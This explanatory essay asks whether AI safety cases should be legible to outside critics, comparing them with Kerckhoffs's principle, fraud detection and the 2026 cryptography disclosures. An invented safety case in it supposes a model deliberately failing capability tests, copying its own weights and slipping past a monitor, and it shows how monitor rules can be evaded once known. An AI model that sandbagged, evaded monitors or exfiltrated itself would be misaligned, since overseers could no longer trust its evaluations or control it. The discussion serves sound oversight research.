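# Security Through Obscurity and AI Safety Arguments: Should Outside Critics Be Able to Read Them?

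## Safety cases, alignment proofs and Kerckhoffs's principle

A safety argument is a reasoned claim, with evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to write these arguments down, mostly as safety cases, which engineers developed for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military equipment. Some researchers hope for a stronger argument, a mathematical proof that a system has the safety property its makers want. In both cases, the developer usually holds most of the evidence and decides how much of it outsiders can see.

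Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have held that nobody should trust a cipher whose strength depends on the enemy not knowing how it works. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a similar rule should apply to safety arguments. Some think an argument is worse if outside critics cannot read it, while others think this only inconveniences the critics.

### What a safety case contains

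The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The ministry expects the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

The standard parts of a safety case are claims, evidence and argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, for instance that a model cannot carry out some harmful task. Evidence establishes the facts, and includes test results, measurements and records of operation. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and engineers often neglect it. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) described cases with hundreds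 of pages of fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident) and very little about how the diagrams related to safety. He noted that a company could own a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case.

In one of Kelly's examples, the top claim is that the logic of an industrial press's control system has no faults. The engineers support this by arguing both that the system meets all its safety requirements and that it is free of every software hazard they identified. A narrower claim further down is that the press can close unexpectedly after its point of no return only if a component fails. The engineers support that claim with fault-tree results and tests aimed at the hazard. The full argument forms a tree, with the broad claim at the top and evidence at the ends of the branches.

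A defeater is a reason to doubt one step in the tree. For example, the fault tree might omit a way for the press to close, or the testers might have used an older version of the software. The writer of the case then has to answer the defeater or accept it as remaining doubt. Testing never covers every situation, so a safety case falls short of proof, and searching for defeaters is a good way to find out by how much.

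AI safety cases have defeaters too. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, responded with the example of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a single faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines even though nobody had hidden anything. The premise may still hold for some kinds of harm, but it needs more support than DeepMind gave it.

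### From reactors to AI laboratories

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the safety case in 1965 for its nuclear industry. Disasters led other industries to adopt the method. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Regulations of 1992 put some of Cullen's main recommendations into effect (Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

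The change moved the burden of proof to the operator. Before, Kelly explains, an operator claimed safety by complying with the regulator's codes. Afterwards, it had to make its own safety argument and persuade someone with it. Defence, aerospace and the railways adopted the same idea, followed later by car makers and healthcare.

That somebody was a regulator. Kelly wanted safety cases to be clear because they usually have to convince a third party, and the ministry's word "comprehensible" also implies a reader, but neither definition includes the public. An oil company could satisfy both with a document that only the company and the regulator ever saw. In the AI debate, then, the tradition supports the view that a safety case must make sense to people other than its authors, but gives much less support to the view that everyone should be able to read it.

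AI developers became interested in safety cases around 2024. Feakins and colleagues trace this interest to early papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, who justified using safety cases by citing their record in dangerous industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety policies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research agenda in 2024. Its researchers have since drafted sample cases, including an argument that a model lacks the skill to help with serious cyberattacks.

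Safety cases fit AI imperfectly. Engineers specify a control system before they build it, whereas developers of a large AI model find out what it can do after they have trained it. Lee and colleagues add that testers often have no agreed right answer to judge a model against, and that a company may build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI developers write the case at the end, to justify a release, and rely too heavily on tests in which nothing bad happened. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the test planes did not crash. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that only endorses decisions already made.

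An alignment proof, by contrast, would be a mathematical proof that an AI system, or a model of it, has a stated safety property. The author first writes a specification, which is a formal statement of the property, for example that no input from a given set can make the system issue a certain command. The author also writes a mathematical description of the system, then derives the property from it. If every step is valid, the conclusion covers all the inputs in the set, including those nobody tested. But if the description omits something about the real machine, or the specification misses the harm people care about, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is flawless. Lee and colleagues list formal methods, which include such proofs, as one of seven families of evidence, so an alignment proof could also serve as one branch of a larger safety case.

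### Kerckhoffs's rules and Shannon's maxim

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), he complained that French experts were recommending wartime ciphers that a moderately practised codebreaker could break in less than an hour. He described an encrypted dispatch that reached the war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war while the official in charge of ciphers was away. A staff officer worked it out in a few hours without the key, and Kerckhoffs called it fortunate that the officer was the minister's son.

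He set out six rules for a cipher that an army would have to live with for years:

1. In practice, if not in mathematics, nobody can break it.
2. It "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", in the translation by Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*.
3. Users can communicate and remember the key without written notes, and can change it when they like.
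4. It works over the telegraph.
5. It is portable, and one person can operate it.
6. It is easy to use, with no mental strain and no long list of rules.

The second of these, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean keeping the tables, code dictionaries and machines secret. Many people in an army have to handle these items, and any of those people may lose one in battle. A key is short, and its users can replace it.

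He also went beyond the rule, writing that the army should accept only a method that it could teach openly in its military schools, that pupils could describe to anyone they liked and that neighbouring countries could copy. Part of his reasoning was that much of people's false confidence in their ciphers came from a lack of serious work on codebreaking.

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, gave the principle a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of ways to scramble a message, with the key determining which one is used. He assumed that the enemy knows the family and the probability of each key, but not which key was chosen. This assumption, shortened to "the enemy knows the system", is known as Shannon's maxim.

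Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He replied that ignorance of the method can count as part of the key. If an interceptor thinks a message may come from any of three types of cipher, the type is one more unknown to which the interceptor can attach probabilities. He also argued that assuming the interceptor knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, since "one must expect his system to be found out eventually".

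Security through obscurity, the policy that both men opposed, is relying on the secrecy of a system's design as its main protection. *Security Through Obscurity* is an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, whose author helped to popularise the slogan against the policy in 1990 and 1991 and later thought that people were misusing it. The essay argues that protection that depends on a secret design is brittle, because little of it remains once an attacker learns the design. But it also argues that secrecy is useful as an extra layer, because it makes an attacker work harder, and the probing this requires may reveal the attack. In a comment below the essay, Ed Felten gave another reason to rely on keys, which is that a designer can calculate the odds that someone will guess a random key, but not the odds that someone will guess the design.

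Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, likewise distinguish between relying on obscurity as the main protection and using it as one measure among many. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They also report that opacity has tended to weaken systems indirectly over decades.

Kerckhoffs's principle also does not require anyone to publish. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, Schneier (2002) argues that a designer should make a system that would remain secure if published, but may still have reasons to keep it private. He argues that publishing helps in cryptography because many people are able and willing to look for flaws in a cipher, and other designers on the same side learn from what they find. Without those conditions, the benefit may disappear. Schneier thought the US government was right to keep its missile-guidance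 algorithms secret, since enemies could use them and few friends could.

Kerckhoffs's principle was developed for ciphers and may or may not suit safety arguments. Kerckhoffs was thinking of an enemy who captures the design, but the person who wants to read a safety argument is more often a critic. Shutting critics out may let mistakes survive, while publishing the argument lets enemies read it too.

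### Disclosed, readable, checkable

People who call for "transparent" safety arguments can mean that the arguments should be disclosed, readable or checkable. An argument is disclosed if outsiders can obtain it. It is readable if a competent outsider can understand it in a reasonable time. It is checkable if a person or a machine can test whether it is correct, whether or not anyone understands it.

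A safety case can be public and still be unreadable. Kelly printed a passage from a real industrial safety case, with the identity of the system removed. Its first two sentences refer the reader to numbered sections of two other documents, and the second sentence is ungrammatical. Hardly anyone could identify the passage's claims, even though it is now publicly available.

The material in Shannon's paper first appeared in a confidential report of September 1946, as Shannon noted when he published it. A mathematician with access to the report could follow the reasoning, but everyone else had to wait until it was declassified.

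An argument can be checkable even if it is unreadable. For example, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can confirm a proof several million lines long that no person will ever read through.

An argument can also be public and clear without giving critics any evidence to test. Barrett and colleagues praised the DeepMind safety case for its clear presentation. One of its premises was that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind described the evidence as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion, with no formal threat model or worked examples. They understood the premise and could look for counterexamples, but DeepMind had given them no evidence to examine.

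An argument is legible if it is both disclosed and readable, so that an outside critic can look for faults in it. Much of the disagreement is about how far checks by a machine, or by a reviewer sworn to confidentiality, can make up for a lack of legibility.

### A small invented safety case

Suppose a laboratory wants its own engineers to use a new model on its internal computers. It worries that the model might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. The laboratory's top claim is that the model is safe for internal use.

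| Supporting claim | Evidence | A defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the dangerous task | It failed all 200 attempts in testing | It may have failed on purpose, or the testers may have given it poor tools |
| The laboratory would catch an attempt | A monitor caught 98% of the bad actions that staff planted | Planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones |
| The model lacks knowledge that it would need | The laboratory filtered the training data by a method it does not disclose | The filter may have missed a great deal |

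Two hundred failures do not establish a success rate of zero. Call the true chance of success on each attempt p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 200 failures in a row is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

The tests are therefore evidence against any success rate above about 1.5%, but they don't rule out lower rates. Even at 1.5%, the model would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

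If the monitor works as well on real attempts as on planted ones, an attempt would both succeed and escape notice at most about 0.03% of the time (1.5% multiplied by 2%). But the multiplication assumes that a model skilled enough to succeed is no better than usual at evading the monitor, and a critic would challenge that assumption first.

The safety case gives no figure for the filter, and nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether the filter is the best of the protections or does nothing. The laboratory may have a decent reason for withholding the details, since a description of what the filter removed could help someone put it back. If the filter is excellent and every figure in the case is honest, should the argument still be rated lower because outsiders cannot examine it?

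## The case for letting outside critics read safety arguments

Supporters of open safety arguments would give less credit to the laboratory with the secret filter, even if the filter is excellent, because a claim that outsiders cannot test should not persuade them much. This view rests on two worries that people often confuse. The first is that authors miss their own mistakes, however honest they are. The second is that authors gain from a favourable verdict. A colleague sworn to secrecy can find an honest mistake, but may be little help if the people in charge would rather nobody found it.

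### Authors miss their own mistakes

Computer security researchers have made this argument for decades. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) wrote that open analysis of ciphers "exposes weaknesses not thought of by the original authors". The text is a four-page draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and it expired without becoming one. Bellovin and Bush also argued that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. They reasoned that hackers gain status by sharing flaws, so the knowledge spreads quickly among them, while professionals who keep quiet deprive other defenders of the chance to find a fix. Bellovin and Bush still wanted the manufacturer to get a short early warning.

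Only part of this carries over to safety cases. A flaw in a safety case can cause harm even if no hacker exploits it, for instance if the laboratory releases a model it wrongly thinks is harmless. The point about repair still applies, since a laboratory cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

The laboratory can't find the hole by testing. Schneier (1999), in *Open Source and Security*, argued that security has nothing to do with whether a product works. A bad cipher encrypts and decrypts as smoothly as a good one, and the only way to tell them apart is for experts to examine both, preferably for years. AI models have a similar problem, because a model that would behave badly only in rare conditions can answer ordinary questions well. Schneier also explained why a company can't just hire the experts. Few people are good enough, and they will put in the time only if they can publish their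 findings. When the US government invited cryptographers to attack the candidates for its new encryption standard, he expected thousands of hours of expert work, and wrote that "no company, no matter how rich, can afford that kind of evaluation".

Hall, Mundahl and Park draw three lessons for AI from this tradition, two of them mainly about error. They say the designers of a system too complicated to describe completely should still publish a model of it, as long as they state the model's limits. Security engineers do this with a threat model, which states what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions, and so also what it doesn't protect. If someone later disproves an assumption, everyone can see which other systems relied on it. For example, the researchers who broke an encryption method called SIDH could point out at once that their attack also worked on SIKE, a leading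 candidate for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

Hall and colleagues think AI researchers are better at stating what they guarantee than what they don't. They would like anyone who thinks of a new threat to be able to look up whether the designers covered it. In the invented safety case, the laboratory could have written that its 98% detection rate applies to planted actions and doesn't cover a model that is trying to evade the monitor, so that critics wouldn't have to work that out themselves.

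Their other lesson about error is the "many eyes" theory, which open-source programmers sum up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Companies pay strangers who report flaws, academic conferences publish attacks, and the US standards agency NIST holds public competitions for new ciphers. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. AI gets less of this outside scrutiny. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings.

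### Where the comparison with security breaks down

Hall and colleagues concede several differences between security and AI. A security engineer can usually publish a design and keep the users' data private. But training data shape how a model behaves, so a critic who can't see them misses part of the design. Publishing them, however, may expose private information. Deciding whom to warn about a flaw is also harder in AI. If a model has memorised a patient's medical records, the finder could tell the developer, the owner of the records or the patient, and their interests may conflict.

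The most awkward difference concerns metrics. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, so disclosing how a developer scores a system may make the score easier to game. Unlike a good cipher, which is just as strong after publication, a published test may no longer measure anything. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, but they still see important benefits in disclosing metrics, because a description of an AI system without them is seriously incomplete. Gaming is nonetheless a real problem for safety cases, whose evidence consists largely of test results.

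One suggestion is that biosecurity is a better comparison for AI than computer security, because vulnerabilities in both AI and biology are hard to fix. If that is right, it weakens Bellovin and Bush's argument, which assumes that defenders can fix the flaws critics find.

### Authors gain from a favourable verdict

*The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz 1989), an essay by a Dartmouth engineering professor who had run a large research laboratory, makes the classic argument from incentives. It distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from cherished errors, which powerful people want to keep for the sake of prestige, politics or money. Removing a cherished error means fighting those people. In open science, the fight takes place in meetings and journals. Kantrowitz thought that in a secret project it almost always becomes a political battle,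 conducted in scientific jargon and won by the side with more power.

He was writing about military technology in peacetime, and he made an exception for emergencies. An organisation founded in a crisis, like the scientific bodies of the Second World War, may recruit people who are not yet in the habit of tolerating the abuse of secrecy, so secrecy can work well for a short time. He expected the abuse to spread if the secrecy lasted.

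His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. The shield would fail if it couldn't distinguish Soviet decoys from warheads. Kantrowitz agreed that the government should keep actual decoy designs secret, but he wanted separate, unclassified research on decoys in general so that the public could judge whether the shield had a chance of working. For the invented laboratory, the equivalent would be public research on how well data filters work, while the laboratory kept its own recipe private.

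There are good replies to Kantrowitz. He gave few examples and almost no sources, and he admitted that researchers like him start out biased towards openness because publishing advances their careers. Private companies routinely develop successful products in secret, and intelligence agencies and defence contractors have done secret technical work for decades without obviously getting worse at it. These replies count against his claim that secrecy gradually weakens an institution. They count less against his distinction between errors, because an organisation can do good work overall and still protect a mistake that its chief executive favours.

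A company can easily become attached to a mistake in its safety case, because correcting it might delay a release. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026) that if only the companies have the latest evidence, officials who want to regulate them must take technical advice from the companies' employees, who have a "massive conflict of interest". Showing the evidence to academics and rival companies would help, since rivals are happy to point out each other's recklessness. But rivals would still share a bias against rules for the whole industry, and the government would have to pick the right academics. The group therefore recommends "total research transparency", under which the public could see nearly all AI research, including code and algorithms, while the models' weights were kept secure.

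The group guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under this plan, compared with 14% under the most secretive alternative that still allows new training. It accepts the leak because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. It also warns of "safety theater", in which companies that can no longer hide their results avoid research that might make them look bad. This weakens the argument from incentives, because openness gives authors a reason not to look for bad news as well as a reason to be careful.

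The remaining lesson from Hall and colleagues is about public trust. Most people who type a card number into a website don't know how encryption works and can't realistically avoid using it, so they rely on other people having checked it. Since few customers ask for transparency, companies have little commercial reason to offer it, and Hall and colleagues think this may justify legal intervention. On this view, the public needs somebody who can read a safety case and doesn't work for the company, even if the public would never read one itself.

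### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates the companies that build them. She wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in September 2026, after AI systems had misbehaved in a series of incidents and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training. People were discussing how outside groups might verify companies' promises and evaluate their safety cases. Cotra thought this was valuable but premature.

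Her reason is that outsiders can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be wrong, and she thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models mostly aren't that precise. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. No one can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

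Cotra wants investigators to produce evidence before they verify anything, by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for inventive ways to test them, as other scientists do. She also wants them to practise "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists would still have to trust an evaluator such as METR not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard questions, because "they should be able to read our reports and form their own views".

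She expects this to help companies learn from each other. Before an industry can agree on safety standards, each company has to understand the others' practices well enough to copy them and see whether they work. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share this information in private, so their researchers read each other's public reports, which usually leave out the practical details they need.

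Publishing would also bring in scientists whose incentives differ from those of company employees. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they have much less to gain from going faster. Cotra predicts that standards written with their help would strike a very different balance between safety and speed. Their involvement would matter even if they found no mistakes, because two people can agree on every fact in a safety case and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

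Finally, openness would let people evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator reports only a verdict, nobody else can tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company could get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Requiring evaluators to publish their evidence and methods would let other scientists see which of them are competent. This is the best argument against relying entirely on confidential reviewers, because the public would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company.

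METR has an interest in more access to companies, but Cotra's proposed rule would also expose METR's own work to criticism. She admits that METR hasn't fully met the rule. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Companies also insist on redactions to protect intellectual property.

Her earlier essay *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes how confidentiality limited METR when it prepared a report on several companies. METR had to decide in advance what argument it would make about risk, then ask only questions obviously related to that argument. It could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than English, but it couldn't make an open request such as "describe your training process in detail", so it had little chance of discovering a problem it hadn't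 already thought of. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the answers, and once more colleagues could, they raised many new considerations.

### From calls for publication to a proposed rule

The idea of publishing safety cases is older than this debate. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed it in October 2024 in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI that the governor had just vetoed, but both thought the public couldn't deliberate about AI without knowing what companies were building. Under their proposal, companies would publish their safety cases, with sensitive intellectual property redacted,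 and scientists and the public could offer feedback. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases. On the oil platforms, by contrast, a regulator read the safety case but the public usually didn't.

Kokotajlo continued the argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), warning that secrecy would increase both the risk of losing control of AI and the concentration of power. By July 2025, Anthropic, a leading developer, was also asking for some disclosure. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, it proposed transparency requirements for companies' safety frameworks and for system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

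Some supporters of openness think safety cases are the wrong thing to publish. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that writing a safety case is bad for its writers' thinking, because their task is to argue that the model is safe. He expects the company to go ahead even if they can't show this, and to press them to make the safety case look good. He would prefer a risk report that collects the most important evidence on both sides, including incidents and broken commitments. Outsiders with no financial conflict of interest would read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the redactions hid key evidence of risk.

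Greenblatt considers the objection that requiring companies only to report evidence is too lenient. People may conclude that a company should stop if it can't make a required safety case, but that it can carry on if it merely reports thin evidence. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases, and that pointing this out wouldn't be enough to stop them.

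Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a rule for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They complain of an "evidential inversion": researchers in most of machine learning expect more disclosure for more important claims, but in AI safety the most important claims often come with the least. An image-recognition paper typically includes its code and a fixed set of test images. But when a company announces that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or its reasons for choosing the danger threshold.

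Under the proposal, authors would list each safety claim in a paper, its scope and the material that someone would need to evaluate it. Then they would choose one of three levels of disclosure:

- **Public:** They release enough for others to rerun the evaluation, and can make the claim at full strength.
- **Controlled:** They show sensitive material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary and their reasons for any redactions. The claim counts as strong but qualified.
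- **Restricted:** They show the material to nobody outside. They can mention the claim as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

Reviewers would check the choice of level, since authors might otherwise call ordinary material dangerous to avoid releasing it. Under these rules, the invented laboratory could keep its filter secret, but if it refused to show the filter even to a confidential panel, it couldn't count the filter as a reason to use the model. This is a sensible way to treat an argument that nobody can examine. The filter may be excellent, but the laboratory can't ask others to rely on it. The rule would cover only conference papers, though, and a company could still say what it liked on its own website.

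### When nobody reads what the company publishes

Publishing an argument doesn't make anyone study it. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system project, rejected the many-eyes theory in eWeek's *Does Openness Help or Hurt?* because most people looking at the code weren't qualified. Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* adds that some readers are looking for an attack nobody else has and will keep quiet about what they find.

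Schneier accepted most of this in 1999, while arguing for open code. Security researchers are busy, and he said he could name a dozen published security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated. He argued that openness helps only if qualified people study the code and the developers promptly fix the flaws those people find.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the readers. Suppose an outsider begins by thinking that a safety claim is as likely to be sound as unsound. The company would announce a sound claim 95% of the time and, because it wants to release its model, an unsound one 60% of the time. Let r be the chance that a qualified critic studies the argument, and d the chance that such a critic finds the fault in an unsound one. If critics never refute a sound claim, the chance that an unrefuted claim is sound is:

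0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60 × (1 − r × d))

If nobody outside the company can read the argument, r is zero and the answer is 61%. If a critic is certain to study it and would find a fault three times out of four, the answer rises to 86%. If the company publishes the argument but there is only a 10% chance that anyone qualified studies it, the answer is 63%, only two percentage points higher than under secrecy.

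So the worry about error supports giving qualified people the time and material to look for faults, and some of them could do this under a confidentiality agreement. Schneier would reply that confidential review attracts too few experts for too short a time, which is a good reason to publish whatever is safe to publish. The worry about incentives specifically supports having readers whom the company didn't choose and can't silence. If the invented laboratory let two specialists inspect its filter in private, they might well find an honest mistake, but outsiders would have much more reason to believe the result if the specialists were free to announce any disagreement.

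## The case for keeping parts of a safety argument secret

Even people who want AI research to be almost entirely public make an exception for the models' weights, so the disagreement is about what else to keep secret. Laboratories have four main reasons to withhold more: publishing a detail might help someone misuse a model, weaken a safeguard, speed up other developers or give away a trade secret. Several of these reasons often apply to the same passage, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether removing it was justified.

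### The reasons laboratories give

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic removed technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ across generations and how its internal research was going. Its stated reasons were to prevent misuse and to avoid disclosing commercially sensitive information.

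The invented laboratory could honestly give any of three reasons for redacting the description of its secret data filter. The description would help someone undo the filter, which would weaken the safeguard. A criminal would also learn from it what knowledge the model lacks, which would help with misuse. And it would save a rival the cost of designing its own filter.

The worry about competitors also comes in two versions. The commercial version is that competitors will get for free a method the company paid to develop. METR accepted that the details Anthropic removed would "plausibly benefit its competitors". The safety version is that publishing a training method could let every developer build more powerful models sooner, which would leave everyone less time to learn how to control them. Anthropic relied on this version in November 2026, when it redacted some of METR's findings about the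 pace of its research because they could accelerate other developers. The safety version would be a good reason for secrecy even if the company had no money at stake. Because it does, an outsider who sees only the redaction can't tell which version explains it.

METR thought Anthropic's 2025 redactions struck a reasonable balance, and that publishing the removed details would have done little for transparency or safety, or even some harm. But it recommended that the public version summarise how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4, since Anthropic's argument depended partly on there being none. Anthropic then disclosed that it had shown METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which measures how much computation a model would have needed if the algorithms had stayed the same. It didn't publish the estimate,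 so the public has to rely on METR's judgment for that step of the argument. METR agreed with withholding it, but noted that these were the only redactions that mattered to its own assessment of the claims.

### Fraud detection and ciphers

A designer can publish a cipher because the key stays secret. Some critics of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, think most AI safeguards have no equivalent of that key. Under version 3 of the policy, from 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers how the company gathers evidence, judges risks, escalates them internally and reduces them. The critics compare publishing these reports to a bank handing its fraud-detection manual to fraudsters.

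Suppose a bank reviews every transfer above $10,000. Fraudsters who learn the rule will send $9,900 instead, and there is no secret key to stop them, because the rule was the whole defence. A laboratory that monitors its models for misuse has similar rules about which requests look suspicious and how many of them will get an account suspended. People who catch fraudsters, spies and malware writers don't usually publish such rules, and the critics see no reason for AI companies to be different. A more general worry is that AI models may learn from published safety methods.

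Whether secrecy is the better policy depends on how many attackers would find out the rules anyway. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the misusers who don't know its rules and 30% of those who do. Let k be the share who learn the rules through leaks or by trial and error. The monitor then catches this share of all misusers:

0.90 × (1 − k) + 0.30 × k = 0.90 − 0.60k

Suppose the laboratory publishes the rules, everyone learns them, and outside critics suggest improvements that raise the catch rate among informed misusers from 30% to 70%. Secrecy still catches more misusers if 0.90 − 0.60k is greater than 0.70, which is true when k is below one third. If a tenth of misusers learn the secret rules, the monitor catches 84% of all misusers, so the laboratory should keep them secret. If half learn the rules, it catches only 60%, and publishing would be better.

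The numbers are made up, but they show what the two sides would have to argue about. Shannon expected an enemy to find out the system eventually, and someone who can open new accounts and see which ones get suspended may learn the rules quickly. Banks respond by changing their rules often. An AI laboratory could do the same and publish the retired rules, which would give critics something to study while helping attackers less than publishing the current ones.

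One weakness of the analogy is that a bank finds out when its fraud detection fails, because customers complain and the bank can count its losses. A secret fraud detector therefore gets constant testing, even though outsiders never read about it. Some AI safeguards, such as those against spam or scams, get similar feedback. But a safeguard against a rare catastrophe may never face a real attempt before the one it has to stop. The laboratory can't rely on routine losses to reveal a flaw in that safeguard, so it needs critics more than the bank does.

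The analogy also doesn't extend to thresholds, which the critics object to Anthropic publishing along with its methods. One threshold concerns AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A threshold is a promise to act at a certain point, and outsiders can't tell whether the company kept that promise if they don't know what the threshold is.

The critics propose that companies share detection methods with vetted organisations under confidentiality agreements, with legal duties about what the recipients may disclose, rather than keep everything to themselves. They admit that this makes public accountability harder and that they can't fully resolve the conflict. They also admit that a private report can leak, since Anthropic's outside reviewers and much of its staff would see a nearly complete version. Like any confidential review, this arrangement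 does little when a company would rather not hear of a mistake, unless the specialists are independent and free to speak.

### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, two AI companies and two governments asked the public to accept a safety claim about cryptography without seeing the evidence.

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack on the new "post-quantum" encryption standards, which should withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to anything in use. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards. The agency, which breaks foreign codes and also advises on protecting those networks, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the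 security of some cryptography already in use.

On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to switch. But the NSA didn't say what the discoveries were or which systems had the weakness (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Many people assumed the warning was about Monday's research.

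Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared up that confusion on Thursday. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported a briefing by Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer. Whitehouse said the discovery concerned other algorithms, which are in use now, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Monday's research. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he told journalists. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He said there was no immediate threat and he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which would remain a matter for national security. The agency kept its timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030.

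On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They didn't affect the post-quantum standards, had nothing to do with Anthropic's published research and weren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

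There is a good case for withholding the methods. A software maker can usually release a fix for an ordinary bug within weeks, but a flaw in a cipher's mathematics can't be fixed, so everyone who uses the cipher has to replace it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, expected to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to a replacement. If they had published a working method in December, attackers would have had months to use it.

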